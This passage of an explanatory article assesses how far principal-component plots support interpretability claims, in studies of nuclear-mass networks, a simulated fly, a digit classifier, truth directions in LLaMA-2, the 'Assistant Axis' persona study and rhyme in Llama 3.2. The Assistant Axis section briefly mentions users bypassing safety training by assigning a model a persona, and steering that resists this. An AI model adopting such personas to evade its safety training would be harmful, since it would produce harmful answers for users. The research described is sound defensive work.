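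The networks without weight decay predicted held-out nuclei about as well as those with it, so the helix is one solution among several. A useful null baseline would be the same network trained on a smooth function of Z and N with no nuclear structure. The frequency check for orbits in looped models would also apply to a helix with several turns.

### Matching components to physical terms

The researchers then examined the activations of the penultimate layer, which the linear readout converts into predictions. Each principal component gives every nucleus a score, and these scores form a map over proton number Z and neutron number N. The researchers used cosine similarity to compare these maps with maps of the physical terms.

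| Component | Pattern over Z and N | Matching term |
|---|---|---|
| PC0 | Rises with both numbers | Volume |
| PC4 | Staircase | Nuclear shell correction |
| PC6 | Alternates between even and odd numbers | Pairing |

The mass formula above omits the shell correction. Protons and neutrons fill separate shells, and nuclei are especially stable when either number is one of the "magic numbers" 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which correspond to full shells. The correction uses P = ν_N ν_Z/(ν_N + ν_Z), where ν_N and ν_Z are the distances from N and Z to the nearest magic number. With 60 protons and 96 neutrons, the distances are ν_Z = 10 and ν_N = 14, so P is about 5.8. With 50 protons, P is zero for almost any N.

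A search over many components and many terms will find some good matches by chance. The researchers could choose from the five terms of the mass formula and several corrections. The maps cover 3,363 nuclei, but smooth maps contain far fewer independent values. If each map were equivalent to 20 independent points, the best correlation between any of ten components and any of ten terms would typically be nearly 0.6 by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for PC4 and PC6, because a random smooth map would not reproduce an alternation between even and odd numbers or steps at the magic numbers.

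The match with PC0 is much less specific. If A were spread evenly between zero and its maximum, A and A^(2/3) would correlate at 0.99, so a component that matches the volume term also matches the surface term. Binding energy itself is nearly proportional to A, and training with weight decay should produce a leading component that follows such a target, whether or not the network has a separate volume term. PCA also could not return the volume and surface terms as two components, because component scores are uncorrelated.

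The targets could also explain the shell and pairing patterns. The energy needed to remove one neutron, E_B(Z, N) − E_B(Z, N − 1), rises and falls as N alternates between even and odd, and it drops after a magic number. A network trained to predict several such energies needs these patterns in its last layer. Kitouni and colleagues found the clearest parity structure when they trained on separation energies, the energies needed to remove particles. For the networks trained on all targets, PCA of the table of targets would show how much of the match was already in the data, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

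The researchers also searched for short formulas that reproduce the component scores. Formulas for PC0 and PC2 alone predicted binding energy with a typical error of about 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the mass formula. For scale, a uranium nucleus has a binding energy of about 1.8 million keV. The researchers acknowledge that the new formula is harder to interpret, and it uses neither PC4 nor PC6. PC4 and PC6 are good evidence that shell and pairing effects can be decoded from the last layer, but they do not show that the network computes binding energy by adding up the terms physicists use.

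### Walking speed in a simulated fly

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MIMIC-MJX*, trained networks to make simulated animals reproduce the recorded movements of real ones. Their fly controller has two parts. An encoder compares the body's current pose with the next five poses in the recording and compresses the result into 60 numbers, which the researchers call the motor intention. A decoder combines these numbers with signals from the body and controls 61 motors at the joints.

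Each input to the PCA was a vector of 1,860 numbers that combined the motor intentions from 31 successive time steps, or about 0.06 seconds of walking. The first component followed the average speed of each clip. The second and third together traced one loop per gait cycle. In linear fits, a clip's mean score on the first component and the frequency of its loop both predicted speed well.

The loop's frequency varied with the fly's speed, which favours a real gait cycle over an artefact of PCA. Neighbouring vectors share 30 of their 31 time steps, so they change smoothly by construction, and PCA could produce waves from them. But the frequency of such a phantom oscillation would depend on the length of the window or recording rather than on the fly's speed.

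The speed axis may simply reflect the encoder's input, which includes the distance between the body's current position and its position in the next five poses. A fly that walks twice as fast covers twice the distance in those steps, so speed is almost directly available in the input, and an untrained encoder might produce a similar axis. The study reports no untrained baseline for the fly.

The decoder gets information about the recorded movement only from the motor intention, so it has to use that vector as a whole. But it might not use the first component to set speed, and Zhang and colleagues did not test this by changing the component. One could add a multiple of v_1, spread over the 31 time steps, and measure whether the fly walks faster. In a related experiment with a rat, a new network supplied motor intentions to a frozen decoder, and the rat reached speeds of up to about 0.6 metres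 per second. This shows that motor intentions can control speed, but not which directions within them do so.

The plot supports the claim that speed is decodable and lies along the leading component. The researchers fairly present it as an example of what their software can do rather than a full account of the controller.

### Digit classes in components four to six

A high-variance component can also vary with something other than the label of interest. In *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades*, Smith, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with five layers of 700 units on images of handwritten digits. The network receives the image at the bottom for 10 time steps, then receives both the image and a digit label, which enters at the top, for 15 more. Training makes each layer less active when the label matches the image and more active when it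 does not.

For matching pairs, the average activity formed a closed loop on the first three components, with little separation between digits. It also formed loops on components 4 to 6, but there the digits were clearly separate. The researchers chose these components because they showed the classes well, so the plot alone is weak evidence.

Smith and colleagues got better evidence from a decoding test, in which they trained small nonlinear networks to recognise the digit from three neighbouring components at a time, moving through the list. Components 4 to 10 contained plenty of information about the digit, while accuracy fell to chance beyond component 20. A researcher who plotted only the first two or three components would probably have wrongly concluded that the layer contained little information about the digit.

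The leading components follow activity common to all the inputs, as with the step axes of COCONUT and CODI. Subtracting the average at each time step would probably move the class information into earlier components.

Some of the class information may come from the label rather than the image, since the label is an input during the last 15 steps. The information cannot all come from the label, because separate decoders trained on the layers' activity became more accurate before the label appeared.

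The network classifies a digit by trying all ten labels and choosing the one that causes the least activity, not by reading the digit from these components. Its choice therefore depends on the squared length of the activity vector, to which high-variance components usually contribute most. Components 4 to 6 may still affect that length, but the study doesn't test whether removing them changes the chosen label.

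### True and false statements

The best-known PCA plots of a language model may be those of true and false statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied the LLaMA-2 models with simple sentences such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". Before plotting, they used an intervention to choose the layer and token. They gave the model a false statement that placed Chicago in Canada, replaced individual hidden vectors with those from a true statement about Toronto, and measured how far each replacement moved the model towards answering "TRUE".

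One influential group of hidden vectors was at the end of the statement, including its final punctuation mark. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the researchers therefore ran PCA on the layer 15 vector at that mark. True and false statements separated clearly on the first two components.

This dominance comes partly from the choice of sentences. Each dataset has one topic and one template, so little varies apart from the names and the truth of the statement. When Marks and Tegmark took hidden vectors at the last word instead of the punctuation mark, the leading components sometimes grouped sentences by that word, such as those ending in "China". The plots show that truth can dominate when other variation is small, but not that it dominates the model's hidden vectors in general.

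For the city sentences, truth also correlated with the log probability that the largest model assigned to the text, at 0.85. Adding "not" reversed the correlation to −0.63, because a sentence like "Paris is not in France" is false but contains a familiar pair of names, which makes it more probable.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the separating axes of the original and negated sentences pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then became perpendicular, and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents both truth and a second property, such as the close association between a city and its country.

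A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose truth moves the hidden vector by a distance t in one direction, and close association moves it by a distance a in a perpendicular direction. For the original sentences, the true ones have both properties, so the difference between true and false is the sum of the two movements. For the negated sentences, the association is reversed, so the difference is the truth movement minus the association movement. The cosine between the two axes is:

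cos = (t² − a²)/(t² + a²)

The cosine is −0.8 when a is three times t, 0 when they are equal, and 0.8 when t is three times a. A model with a shared truth direction can therefore still have perpendicular axes, if truth and association have equal effects. The alignment in later layers also counts against probability as the explanation, because probability would make the axes point in opposite directions.

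Later studies found similar patterns with other methods. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that a single direction separates true and false affirmative statements, but that adding negated statements requires a second dimension. This fits the calculation, since the sum and difference of two movements span a plane. For affirmative statements, the first component held about 60% of the variance in a PCA of twelve averages, one for the true and one for the false statements in each of six topics. This figure is weak evidence about the variance of individual hidden vectors.

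*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured how well probes generalise in every layer. Probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on similar facts from layer 4 onwards. But on negated facts, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. AUROC is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means that every false statement scored higher than every true one. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that failures on negation depend more on the language model than on the type of probe, and compares several Llama models to test this.

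Marks and Tegmark found evidence that the model uses directions they had identified with true/false labels. Moving hidden vectors along these directions caused the model to treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. The difference between the mean vectors of true and false statements had a stronger effect than directions from other probes. That direction is probably close to a leading principal component in these datasets, but the experiment does not show that the component has the same effect.

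### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied PCA to the personas that language models can adopt. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all trained to behave as a helpful assistant by default. They listed 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with help from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4. For each role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions to collect 1,200 answers.

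A language model then rated whether each answer expressed the role fully, partly or not at all. Fully and partly expressed roles gave separate vectors, each the average of the middle-layer hidden vectors over all tokens in the corresponding answers. This produced 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

The first component had fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and roles such as reviewer and consultant at the other. The roles' positions were similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The researchers also projected the model's default persona onto the same axes. On a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the default persona was 0.03 from an end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of the next nine. They had fitted the axes without it, which makes its extreme position more convincing.

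Lu and colleagues also subtracted the average of the fully expressed role vectors from the default persona's vector and called the result the Assistant Axis. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 in each model's middle layer. At a cosine of 0.71, the first component accounts for half of the axis's squared length, so the two directions are related but far from identical. They recommend using the difference vector for other models, because the first component may not follow the same property there.

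The first component dominates the variation between role averages, but this is a much narrower kind of variation than that between hidden vectors in ordinary use. Across 18,777 responses from a chat dataset, all the persona components together explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance. The rest probably comes partly from differences in the content and syntax of the responses.

The choice of roles could also have shaped the axis, since a list with many roles like ghost and bard makes their difference from roles like consultant a large source of variance. When the researchers replaced the roles with 240 personality traits, the first component again separated traits expected of an assistant, such as calm and methodical, from traits such as flippant and bitter. This makes it less likely that the axis resulted from the choice of roles.

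Writing style is harder to rule out. The researchers gave the trained version of Gemma's answers to the base version, which has had no assistant training, and found nearly the same components. They conclude that the axis probably exists before assistant training. The result also fits an axis that separates measured, analytical prose from theatrical prose, a distinction any capable language model would need to represent.

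Steering experiments add to the evidence from the plot. While the model answered questions such as "Who are you?", Lu and colleagues added multiples of the Assistant Axis to the hidden vectors at every token in a middle layer. They used 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and researcher. Without steering, the models usually played these roles while still identifying as an AI. Steering slightly away from the assistant end made them more likely to adopt the role fully, and steering further produced a mystical or theatrical style. The balance between these two effects varied by model.

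Moving the hidden vectors towards the assistant end of the axis reinforced helpful and harmless behaviour. Limiting their position along the axis to its normal range reduced harmful or bizarre answers, including when users tried to bypass safety training by assigning the model a persona, and did not degrade capabilities.

Most of these experiments used the difference vector, but a comparison found the first component equally effective. The case is therefore evidence that the model uses the first component, as well as that this component explains the most variance among role averages. The component's name is still an interpretation, because the theatrical style that appears under strong steering suggests that the direction changes style along with identity.

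### A vowel chart from one attention head

Llama 3.2 learns from text, yet it can produce rhymes. In *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025) trained a linear probe to predict the sounds of an English word from its embedding in the one-billion-parameter version. The probe was correct for about 96% of words, compared with 42% for random embeddings. Each of its 44 rows gives a direction for one sound.

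The researchers then searched for the part of the model that uses these sounds. They ran the model on two rhyming prompts and copied the output of one attention head at a time from one run to the other. A head in layer 12 had the largest average effect on the answer, 0.48 on a scale where 1 is a complete change. The next largest was 0.19.

The vowel chart plots the probe's sound directions on the principal components of this head's outputs for 5,742 words. Phoneticians arrange vowels by how far forward and how high the tongue is in the mouth. On the first two components, front vowels tended to have positive scores and back vowels negative ones, and each group was mostly ordered from high to low. Several vowels were out of place, including /a/ and /ɪ/, the vowel in "sit".

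McLaughlin and colleagues responded by drawing a new chart that puts the vowels where the model appears to place them. They suggest that the misplaced vowels differ because they often occur in diphthongs, which combine two vowel sounds. Because the new chart was drawn to fit the plot, it cannot also be used to test the plot. There are also so few vowels that a correct order could arise by chance. Three vowels in random order would be correctly ordered one time in three, if either direction counts. The paper reports no comparison with shuffled vowel labels.

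The researchers also projected the head's outputs for 2,000 words onto the same axes, and these clustered around the directions for their vowels. They multiplied the outputs' scores by 25 and added 8 to each to make the two sets overlap. This preserves the arrangement of the clusters but makes their match with the sound directions look closer than it was.

In the paper, adding one vowel's direction to a word's embedding and subtracting another's changed the rhymes the model produced, so the probe's directions affect rhyming. Copying the head's output showed that the head also affects rhyming. Neither experiment changed a principal component, so the evidence for the vowel chart is mostly the plot.

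### The cases and their checks

The table lists the two nuclear results separately because the evidence for them differs. "Not reported" means the study describes no such check for that component.

| Case | Other data or models | Baseline or alternative explanation | Change along the component | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitouni and colleagues: number order, PC0 of the embeddings | Passed across seeds, but confounded with the amount of data | Smooth baseline not reported | Passed | Decodable, dominant, used |
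| Kitouni and colleagues: shell and pairing terms, PC4 and PC6 of the penultimate layer | Not reported | PCA of the targets not reported | Truncation only | Decodable |
| Zhang and colleagues: fly speed, component 1 | Not reported | Untrained encoder not reported | Not reported | Decodable, dominant |
| Smith and colleagues: digit class, components 4 to 6 | Not reported | Label input explains only part of the result | Not reported | Decodable, but not dominant |
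| Marks and Tegmark: truth, components 1 and 2 | Mixed, with failures on negation in earlier layers | Probability is unlikely to explain the later layers | Passed for directions found with labels | Decodable, dominant in curated data, used along labelled directions |
| Lu and colleagues: Assistant Axis, component 1 | Passed in three models and with traits | Writing style not ruled out | Passed | Decodable, dominant among role averages, used |
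| McLaughlin and colleagues: vowel chart, components 1 and 2 | Failed for several vowels | Shuffled vowel labels not reported | Not reported | Weak evidence that vowel position is decodable |
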